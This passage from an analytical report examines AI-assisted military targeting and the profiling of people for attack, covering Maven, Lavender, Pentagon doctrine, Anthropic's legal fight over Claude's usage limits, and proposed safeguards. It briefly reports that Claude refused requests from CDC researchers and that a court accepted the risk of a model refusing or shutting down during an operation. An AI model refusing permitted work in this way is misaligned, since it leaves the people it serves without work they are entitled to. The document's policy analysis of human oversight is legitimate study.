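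Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies. If so, an automatic check was technically possible, though this does not show that anyone had asked Palantir for one before February.

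The officials also blamed time pressure and staff cuts. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. A review might not have caught the mistake, but it would have included mapping the civilians around the site.

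The evidence therefore supports only the limited claim that people entered and kept the wrong classification, and that software helped move it quickly through a process in which some of them relied on a check that did not exist. Even this claim rests on unnamed officials' descriptions of an unpublished report.

The attack was not a proxy killing, because the planners chose a site and, if they were after the commander, a particular man. But the same kind of mistake could happen with a profile. Suppose an analyst recorded the phone repairman as a member of the armed group in 2019. An officer who expected the software to flag the record as seven years old would be relying on the same nonexistent check.

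### What the Pentagon has put in writing

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces decide what to attack, without public disclosure. The manual is not classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg obtained the new edition and described it in a report carried by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", "in which a human initiates actions". It envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the phone repairman's case, there is currently no attack if the officer never gets round to the file. If the software could start an attack and the officer could only stop it, the same delay would lead to the man's death.

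The chapter may not mean that, because the passages Bloomberg quotes do not specify which actions AI would initiate, and these could be as minor as pointing a camera at a building. The passages also describe a possible future and do not authorise anything. But the authors do write that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

The manual also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and says in an appendix that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". It holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. It acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply those guidelines.

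One suggested use of AI that bears directly on profiling is to corroborate information by quickly comparing data from several platforms. This would help if the platforms had observed different things, but not if they had only recorded the same contacts, as with the repairman's calls and social media links.

When asked about the manual, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Hegseth had told senators that "humans make decisions". Both statements are compatible with the manual because they describe the present. Neither statement covers whether the human who decides has enough time and evidence to reach a different decision.

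In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued a memorandum telling the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. AP reports that it requires the Pentagon to issue an updated directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. It also calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and forbids unlawful surveillance of the American people. The privacy protections that AP describes are for American citizens, so they would do little to protect people abroad whose records an army would screen for targets.

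Three months later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. The plan includes new career paths for specialists, and testing in exercises and, where possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component.

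The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets a date of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, with no mention of scoring people. The command would make autonomous weapons more routine, but it would matter for proxy killing mainly if someone later connected those weapons to lists of scored people.

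### Evidence from other armed forces

Israel's army is the only one for which there is detailed public evidence of using software to score people for attack. The Israeli military denies using software to predict who is a terrorist. Khan and Kumar describe its tools as layers. A platform called Alchemist combines surveillance feeds, intercepted communications, biometric records and older intelligence. Fire Factory then sorts potential targets into categories, before Gospel and Lavender produce their lists.

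If that description is right, the same data is used to find both buildings and people. This could make it easier for other armies to start profiling, because the main expense is collecting and linking the data. An army that has already done so to find launchers could add a program that ranks people at much lower cost. But it would also need detailed records on the population. Israel has these for Gaza, whereas the United States would have much less on a country it had just begun to fight.

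Not every use of AI against a person delegates the lethal decision to algorithmic profiling. In November 2020 agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a remotely controlled machine gun. Khan and Kumar, citing the New York Times, write that the gun was programmed to recognise his face. Mossad had chosen him by name, so the software only had to confirm that he was the man in the car.

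Britain has planned and funded faster targeting, though the evidence here does not show that its forces score people for attack. In a 2021 strategy quoted by King, the Ministry of Defence complained that data sat in "silos" and called for a single store that algorithms could search. In 2025 the British government said it would spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, to connect sensors with weapons. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the research charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry will struggle to tell whether better targeting software has made its attacks safer.

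NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. The alliance said it would use the software for combining intelligence, planning, and finding targets. The purchase gives officers from many countries a common tool, but it does not commit NATO to profiling people, and there is no public evidence that NATO does so.

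In Ukraine, both sides use software to recognise vehicles and positions in drone footage. Ukraine has also used facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers and check people's identities, but neither use involves predicting whether someone fights. Airwars says the technology in its fictional story about Christo is in use in Ukraine, but this claim is about the components and does not establish that Ukrainian officers attack people because of a score. They have less reason to use scores this way, since most of their targets are soldiers of an invading army.

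Evidence about Russia also concerns autonomous weapons more than the profiling of individuals, since a weapon can pick out a truck without assessing its driver. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, though this account comes from Russia's enemy.

Human Rights Watch documented a police system in Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live, that flagged people for investigation because of everyday behaviour such as how they used their phones. The authorities then detained many of them. This shows that China can profile a large population, but not that its armed forces use such profiles to kill. King's evidence on the Chinese military is mostly about drones, including a swarm of 119 that a state company flew in 2017.

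The known evidence of armed forces scoring people for lethal targeting comes only from Israel. The United States may be a second case because of SKYNET, but that program's effect on strikes is disputed. Other countries may be doing this in secret. Israeli officers talked to reporters, and an American leak exposed SKYNET. A Russian or Chinese officer who did the same would take a much greater risk, so the lack of reports from those countries is weak evidence that they do not score people this way.

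### The four tests applied

| Force | Software for | Repeated use | Guidance, training and budgets | No special authority | No reasons demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Objects and sites | Yes | Yes | Largely | No, Congress demands them |
| United States | Persons | Known for surveillance, disputed for strikes | Nothing public | Unknown | Unknown |
| Israel | Objects and sites | Yes | A dedicated staff, no public manual | Unknown | Unknown |
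| Israel | Persons | Yes, officers say; the military disputes this | No public manual | Yes, after about two weeks of war, officers say | Unknown inside the military; outsiders demand them |
| Britain | Objects and sites | Unknown | Plans and funding | Unknown | Unknown |
| NATO | Objects and sites | Unknown | Has bought Maven | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukraine | Objects and sites | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
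| Russia | Objects and sites | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| China | Objects and sites | Drone demonstrations | National AI strategy | Unknown | Unknown |
| Britain, NATO, Ukraine, Russia and China | Persons | No public evidence of lethal use | Nothing public | Unknown | Unknown |

Repeated use is the easiest sign of standard practice to judge. The United States has used Maven in several theatres since 2017, and Central Command now treats a thousand targets a day as a standing capacity. An officer of Israel's Unit 8200 described a tool for scoring people that the unit had used in Gaza in 2021, and the accounts of Lavender concern the war that began in 2023. Two campaigns by one army show that scoring people was more than a single experiment, but not that it is a general trend.

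The two kinds of software differ most in guidance, training and budgets. The Pentagon has a manual, a department-wide system and plans for specialist careers, all of which would remain in place after a change of commander. No army has published guidance on what score, based on what data, is enough to justify attacking a person. Israeli officers described instructions that their superiors gave during the war. Such instructions can lapse when the war ends, or become settled practice without anyone writing them down.

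Stanley said the whole department had Maven, and American staff do not need special permission to use it. Lyngaas reports that the law of war makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Lavender, as the officers described it, is the clearest known case of an exception becoming routine, because after one check of a sample nobody had to ask again about each name. The Israeli military disputes their account.

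Safeguards can also stop being routine. The civilian harm teams had regularly reviewed targets in recent years, but their review was never mandatory, so the Pentagon could leave them out of planning for Iran without anyone having to approve an exception.

The United States has faced demands to explain itself since Minab. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran. Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited the school.

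But Congress has been unable to get an answer. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, and Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the 3 November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since the elections either. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing and could delay the handover by continuing to do so. After the 2021 Kabul strike, by comparison, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks.

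If officials learn they can wait out such demands, the test of reasons could eventually be met in practice, even while legislators keep writing letters. Demands are also more likely after an attack like Minab, which left a ruined school for everyone to see. When an army kills one man at home and calls him a militant, few outsiders will know there is anything to ask about.

### Pressures for and against adoption

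Hegseth justified his new command by saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The need for speed is a strong reason to automate the search for a missile launcher, which may be gone in minutes, but a much weaker reason to score people, because an army usually loses little by delaying an attack on a low-ranking suspect at home.

King also points to rivalry, citing China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and an American colonel who worked on Project Maven and said the United States was in an "AI arms race". But armies preparing to fight each other mostly need to find ships, aircraft and headquarters. They can identify the crew of a destroyer as enemy forces without profiling the individuals aboard.

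The desire to save staff time and use surplus data bears more directly on profiling. Kurilla said that a shortage of analysed data had limited the pace of American operations in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Software then sped up the analysis and allowed far more strikes, but the military needed more people to review all the potential targets. An army in this position can hire more reviewers, attack fewer targets or check each target less, as the army described by Abraham's sources did.

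AI models also increasingly run on hardware in the field, according to Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, who told Khan and Kumar that this could let a single surveillance drone make "powerful inferences". An officer far from headquarters might then be able to profile people without the staff or lawyers who now check a list before an attack.

Minab shows that errors can speed up adoption, even though they should slow it. Palantir responded by adding more automation to Maven, and several targeting experts told Bloomberg that AI could help prevent such mistakes, for instance by comparing a proposed target with public maps. This is a sensible use of software, since a map can show that a building is a school. The same check would not work for profiles of people, because no comparable public source shows who belongs to an armed group.

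Law and alliances also exert some pressure. The UN mission held that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify its target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission cannot punish anyone, and the United States does not belong to the council that appointed it. But most American allies, unlike the United States, have joined Additional Protocol I, whose rules on doubt and verification would bind a British officer even if an ally's software had produced the name. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats because it considered the American strikes on them unlawful, although the US secretary of state called the story false. Withholding intelligence would matter more for profiling, which depends on collecting as much data as possible.

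Some senior officers are wary as well. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command and commanded the first of the boat strikes, said in 2026 that troops had to be "very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force. He could imagine AI choosing targets, but only once people were confident it would deliver violence "only where we intend it". Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the current approach to sprinting with scissors.

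Bradley's condition is easier to satisfy for objects than for people. Engineers can test launcher-recognition software on launchers, but they rarely have a reliable set of confirmed members and civilians for testing a profile. Good test results for objects could still give officers confidence in the whole system, including the part that ranks people.

The armies with the most reason to adopt profiling are probably those fighting guerrillas or holding occupied territory, rather than those of great powers preparing to fight each other. Their enemy wears no uniform, and the state can obtain telephone records. Many governments facing an insurgency at home already meet both conditions, and they would not need a system as large as Maven to start.

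## What firms contribute and what they refuse

An army that wants to profile people can buy most of what it needs. In the phone repairman's case, one company might rent out the servers that hold the telephone records, and another might supply a general language model that summarises his file. A third might build the program that ranks him, and a contractor might fly the drone. These companies differ in how closely they are involved in choosing whom to kill, what they can find out about that choice, and what they can stop.

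| Role | Example | How close to the choice of a person | What the firm can know | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying data or storage | Microsoft's cloud | Usually distant, though the records may be the raw material for a list | Which services a customer uses and how heavily, but often not the content | Its own service, after which the customer may move the data elsewhere |
| Supplying a general model | Anthropic's Claude | Depends on what staff ask it to do | How the model behaves in tests, but not what staff type on classified systems | Future versions and contracts, but little once a model is installed |
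| Building targeting software | Palantir's Maven | Close, because the design affects which targets officers see and with what evidence | How the software works, and whatever the customer reports | It can change functions, add warnings or end support |
| Using force | A contractor flying armed drones | Closest, since its staff carry out the attack and may choose the target | The order and perhaps the evidence behind it | The attack itself |

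A single firm can supply both the data and the software. Wood and colleagues describe how Clearview AI offered Ukraine a facial recognition system built on images it had taken from the internet, including, by its own account, 2 billion from Russian social media.

### Microsoft and the stored phone calls

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Such an archive could supply traits for a profile, but also evidence that a profile lacks, such as a recording of a man taking an order to attack. A storage company cannot tell from the volume of data which way its customer is using it.

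A Microsoft review found preliminary evidence that supported the reports, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud and AI services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. He also said that Microsoft does not read customers' content in such reviews, so it had relied on its own business records. The company was enforcing its terms of service against mass surveillance and made no finding about how Israel chose its targets.

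The withdrawal also came late. Unit 8200 appeared to move the calls out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, according to excerpts from the Guardian's later report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the calls to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel, and Human Rights Watch called the decision a first step that affected specific technologies and one unit.

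### Google leaves Maven and Palantir defends it

Google had faced a similar choice over software that was closer to the attack. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested its work on Project Maven. Google said the software flagged images for people to review. It then announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It did not rule out other military work.

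In February 2025 Google removed those two commitments from its principles. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should work with like-minded governments to support national security. Google's exit from Maven had not stopped the project, because the Pentagon found other suppliers.

Palantir now makes Maven's main software. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in 2020 that the company's product is sometimes used to kill people. The company defends this as helping Western democracies. It has said that it has no connection with Lavender or Gospel, although it supports other Israeli military work.

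After the Minab school attack, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in Maven, but that reply does not address the software's design. The developer decides whether officers see how old a record is, whether the screen separates an algorithm's prediction from a human report, and how many steps it takes to approve a target. Palantir added checks for outdated intelligence after the attack, so it had some power over how easily officers could catch such a mistake.

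The customer makes other choices, including whom to flag. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, which combines satellite images, radar, social media posts and other data. Palantir claims that the product can automatically notify staff when the data meet rules that users have written. If an army used such a tool to flag everyone who had changed SIM cards and called several suspects, it would be applying its own profile with the company's software. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, rejects the companies' claims of precision and argues that they really provide killing at scale. Her criticism is strongest when an army uses the software to attack more people. An army could also use the same product to look for evidence that a flagged man is a civilian.

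### Anthropic's two limits

The largest dispute over a firm's right to set limits concerns Claude, Anthropic's general model. American defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public. They allowed staff to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

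In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, an objection that better models might remove. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and better models would make that problem worse.

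Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February. He called its concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk to national security, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

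Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March, when American forces were already using Claude in the war against Iran, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

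Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law at issue. Her evidence included a 4 March email in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Amodei he thought they were "very close" on the contract language they were still negotiating. Michael had written the memorandum describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat two days earlier.

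The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on the other designation. In April it declined to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it voted two to one to uphold it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. It held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

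The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the one in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

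Steptoe also says the majority was persuaded by Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and by Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms. Lin's ruling makes both pieces of evidence look weaker. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also discusses what is apparently the episode behind the second claim. The government said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

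Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Rehearing petitions usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one better odds than usual because of the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

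No decision on the petition had been reported by the start of December 2026, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its contracts under one law, while Lin's injunction blocked the other designation and Trump's government-wide ban. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions broader than the two limits described in Lin's ruling.

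### What a model's supplier can see and stop

The lawsuits produced unusually clear evidence of how little control such a supplier has. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot do this. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what staff ask it. Software on the military version gives each request a risk score, which Anthropic also cannot see. The company's usage policy is a contractual promise that it has no technical means of enforcing.

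A supplier has more influence before delivery. The Washington court relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model, and a company could train one to refuse certain requests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it, which gives them a chance to find such refusals. But tests may not cover every request staff will make in a war, so the government's worry about unexpected refusals has some basis.

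The same facts limit what Anthropic can be expected to know about a particular killing. If an officer asked Claude to summarise the phone repairman's calls and then approved an attack, the company would have no way of finding out. Even the army might not keep a record of Claude's role. Hehir writes that the Pentagon, when asked about American strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether they had involved AI.

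### Profiling within the limits

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have protected the repairman. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not cover his records because he is not an American. The attack is not autonomous warfare because an officer approves it, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on the decision. The military terms expressly allowed staff to analyse foreign intelligence, which could include searching a year of phone records for suspicious contacts.

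Amodei's reasons also apply to some uses that his limits allow. If a model makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone, an officer who approves its suggestions without checking them will pass on many of the same mistakes. AI can also assemble scattered records into a picture of everyone's life as easily in a foreign town as in an American one. Anthropic could answer that intelligence services have always watched foreign enemies, that American law gives its own citizens special protection, and that a person who reviews the output can catch errors. The last answer holds only if the reviewer actually checks the output before deciding whether to approve it.

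Four advocacy groups raised this gap in a brief to the court in March 2026. One of them, the Abolitionist Law Center, argues that Anthropic's claim overlooks the harm from semi-autonomous AI that armed forces already use. In the brief, the groups accuse the Pentagon of using Claude to commit war crimes in Iran. Reports that Claude helped flag potential targets do not establish this, because they do not show which attacks resulted or whether those attacks were unlawful. But the groups are right that a company can keep its promise on autonomous weapons while its model helps put people on a target list.

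### Companies that use force themselves

A company would itself commit a proxy killing if its staff attacked someone because he fitted a profile. Contractors have long worked close to such decisions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2015 that private analysts were watching drone footage for the American military, though military personnel still decided whether to fire. An analyst who tells a crew that a man on the screen is probably a fighter can strongly influence whether he dies.

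Vectus Global appears to have gone further in Haiti. Erik Prince, who runs the firm and founded the security company Blackwater, said in August 2025 that it had a ten-year agreement with the Haitian government to fight the gangs that control most of the capital. News reports said it operated mainly with drones, alongside a task force led by the prime minister. In September, a drone attack in the capital, apparently aimed at a gang leader celebrating his birthday, killed at least eight children.

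That attack does not look like a proxy killing. If the attackers were after a gang leader they knew by name, the children were bystanders, and a better profile would not have saved them. A private firm's involvement does not show that anyone used profiling in the other attacks. To establish that, investigators would need to know how the task force decided that a man belonged to a gang, and whether it required evidence of anything he had done.

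Profiling would be especially unreliable in an area under a gang's control, because residents may have to pay the gang or pass its checkpoints every day. The stricter limits of human rights law would also apply unless the fighting amounts to an armed conflict.

### Who should be able to refuse?

If a company learns that an army attacks people based on unchecked scores, supplies something the army needs to do so, and could bear the consequences of stopping, it shares responsibility for the deaths that follow. Microsoft could claim ignorance much more plausibly before the newspapers published their findings than afterwards. A firm that built a program to rank people by suspicion would find it hard to claim ignorance at all. Anthropic falls between the two because it cannot see individual requests but knew that the Pentagon was using Claude for intelligence work.

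A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That is a sound reason not to let officers blame a program, but its suppliers may also be to blame, because several parties can be responsible for the same death. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which joined the March brief, argues that Anthropic and its executives, as well as American officials, could face prosecution. Prosecuting Anthropic would be difficult, because prosecutors would have to link the firm to a particular crime even though it could not see the requests.

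Firms often reply that if they refused, someone else would take the work, and some evidence supports this. The Pentagon replaced Google, Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move to Amazon, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. But replacement takes time. Trump's order allowed up to six months to remove Claude, and American forces went on using it in a war. A refusal can therefore make the practice harder even when it does not stop it. The availability of another supplier is also a poor excuse for helping with something the firm believes is wrong.

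The most serious objection to corporate limits is that nobody elected the companies. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks those most accountable to the public should set the terms of war. When Palantir went public in 2020, Karp similarly asked whether society wanted a small group of Silicon Valley engineers to settle its most consequential moral questions. Yet Palantir also chooses its customers, and has said it will not work with the Chinese Communist Party.

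The objection has merit because executives answer to shareholders, and their limits may change with the market, as Google's did. A company could also use its power to prevent restraint, for instance by refusing to let an army slow down the company's software to add a second check. People who welcome corporate vetoes because they agree with Anthropic's limits would also have to accept vetoes from companies whose limits are worse.

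Declining to sell a product is different from commanding an army. Anthropic's supporters argue, in a brief described by the Society for the Rule of Law, that a private company may configure its products as it likes for lawful uses and that the Pentagon may turn them down. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. According to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026), Anthropic now argues that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection could be the next company designated a supply-chain risk.

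The appeal to democratic authority is also weaker where the law sets no specific rule. Lyngaas reports that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate". Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers would normally settle such questions, often in secret, and Congress might never vote on them. This is a stronger argument for legislation than for leaving the matter to companies, but until Congress legislates, there may be no specific limit unless a company sets one. People abroad whose records the software screens have no vote on either the law or the company's limits.

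The form of a limit also matters. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. That arrangement would give executives a say in individual operations, and the government would have good reason to reject it. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. A term agreed before delivery lets the Pentagon decide whether to buy the product on that condition. Such a term could prohibit nominating people for attack on the basis of a profile alone, which neither of Anthropic's two limits did.

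## Safeguards that could limit the practice

The most direct safeguard against proxy killing is a rule against attacking anyone without first finding evidence of what that person has done or what role they hold. The Israeli military reportedly had a similar rule before the war in Gaza and relaxed it when it wanted more targets. Because an army can relax such a rule, it also needs to tell commanders how unreliable a target list is and let outsiders check afterwards whether officers followed the rule.

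| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Does it exist? | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of targeting software | An army adopts a tool it cannot use lawfully | For weapons, but disputed for software that only proposes targets | Government lawyers |
| Error rates measured on the population to be screened | Commanders rely on an accuracy figure from another place or threshold | One sample check, according to officers who used Lavender | A test office outside the command |
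| Ban on certain traits | Errors fall mostly on one clan or occupation | No known rule | Auditors with access to the data |
| Independent evidence about the person | Officers treat resemblance as proof | Israel's pre-war rule, later relaxed, according to The Washington Post | Commanders and military lawyers |
| Written reason | Nobody can question a score | No known rule for profiles | Military lawyers and courts |
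| Minimum review and a cap per reviewer | Approval becomes a formality | No known rule | Commanders and inspectors |
| Logs of scores and approvals | Nobody can reconstruct the decision | A US Senate committee has proposed them | Legislators, inspectors and courts |
| Casualty investigation | The army never learns of its mistakes | In the United States, with far fewer staff than before | Legislators and courts |
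| Compensation | The family bears the cost of the mistake | In the United States, at the military's discretion | Legislators and courts |
| Published error rates | Outsiders cannot tell how often the army is wrong | No known example | Legislators |

### Before an army uses the software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. New missiles clearly need this review, and so do programs that rank people, because an army that attacks whoever scores above 80 has adopted a new method of choosing targets. A government can argue that such a program is exempt because it fires nothing and only informs an officer, but it makes little sense to review a missile and ignore how the army decides where to send it.

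Reviewers would need to know how the army plans to use the program, because it could be lawful for generating leads but not for selecting targets. An army could evade the review by getting the program approved for surveillance and later using it for attacks. It could also change the program after approval, as Unit 8200 reportedly did about 150 times during one short operation. The approval should therefore lapse when the army changes the program's purpose or threshold, or when an update changes who is on the list. These reviews are usually internal and secret, so outsiders may not know whether one took place.

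The reliability of a legal review depends on the test results behind it. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and so are testing it on the battlefield. It adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

A local test need not take long. Suppose an army has the first list from the worked example, with 25,800 names. Before attacking anyone, it picks 400 names at random and has analysts investigate each for five hours, the longest vetting time the Post reported. That takes 2,000 hours, or two weeks for 25 analysts. If they could correctly determine who was a fighter in every case, they would find that about 62 per cent were, give or take five percentage points. The army should also sample the names just above the threshold, because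 a smaller share of them are fighters than the average suggests. When the army in the example lowered its threshold, only 9 per cent of the added names were fighters.

The officers who described Lavender said that the Israeli military checked a sample, then took the result as permission to stop checking individuals. A testing rule should therefore specify what analysts may do after a good result. It could let them use the list for leads, for instance, but never let them skip the inquiry into each person. Someone outside the command should also run the test, since a commander who wants more targets has a reason to accept a figure that overstates the system's accuracy.

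A Pentagon office independently tests weapons in realistic conditions, but the latest Pentagon budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also calls for tests of AI systems' security and reliability, according to Mondaq's summary. But a program can be reliable in the ordinary engineering sense, running every day without a fault, and still produce a list made up mostly of civilians.

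An army could also forbid engineers to use certain traits, such as clan, religion or place of birth. This would prevent the crudest form of guilt by association, but software can infer a banned trait from other data. If most members of a clan live in two districts and call one another, their addresses and contacts will identify the clan almost as well as a label would.

Auditors can detect whether software is using proxies for a banned trait, such as clan or occupation, by comparing how often it flags people from each group whom investigators have confirmed as civilians. This requires the data that the engineers may not use, so someone else has to hold it. A ban may also make the software less accurate overall if the trait helps predict membership in an armed group. An army that considers clan an unjust reason to suspect someone would have to accept that loss.

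### When an officer decides

An officer can easily evade a requirement for independent evidence by counting the same evidence twice. The phone repairman's file might contain a list of his contacts, a map of his movements and a language model's summary of both, all drawn from one telephone company's records. A useful rule would require the officer to trace each item to its origin and disregard anything based on the data that the software scored.

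The Pentagon already applies a similar principle to computer code. Its rules for software developers, which took effect in September 2026, treat AI-written code as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any such code that affects a function critical to safety or security. No army has published an equivalent rule for algorithmic scores that could lead to someone's death.

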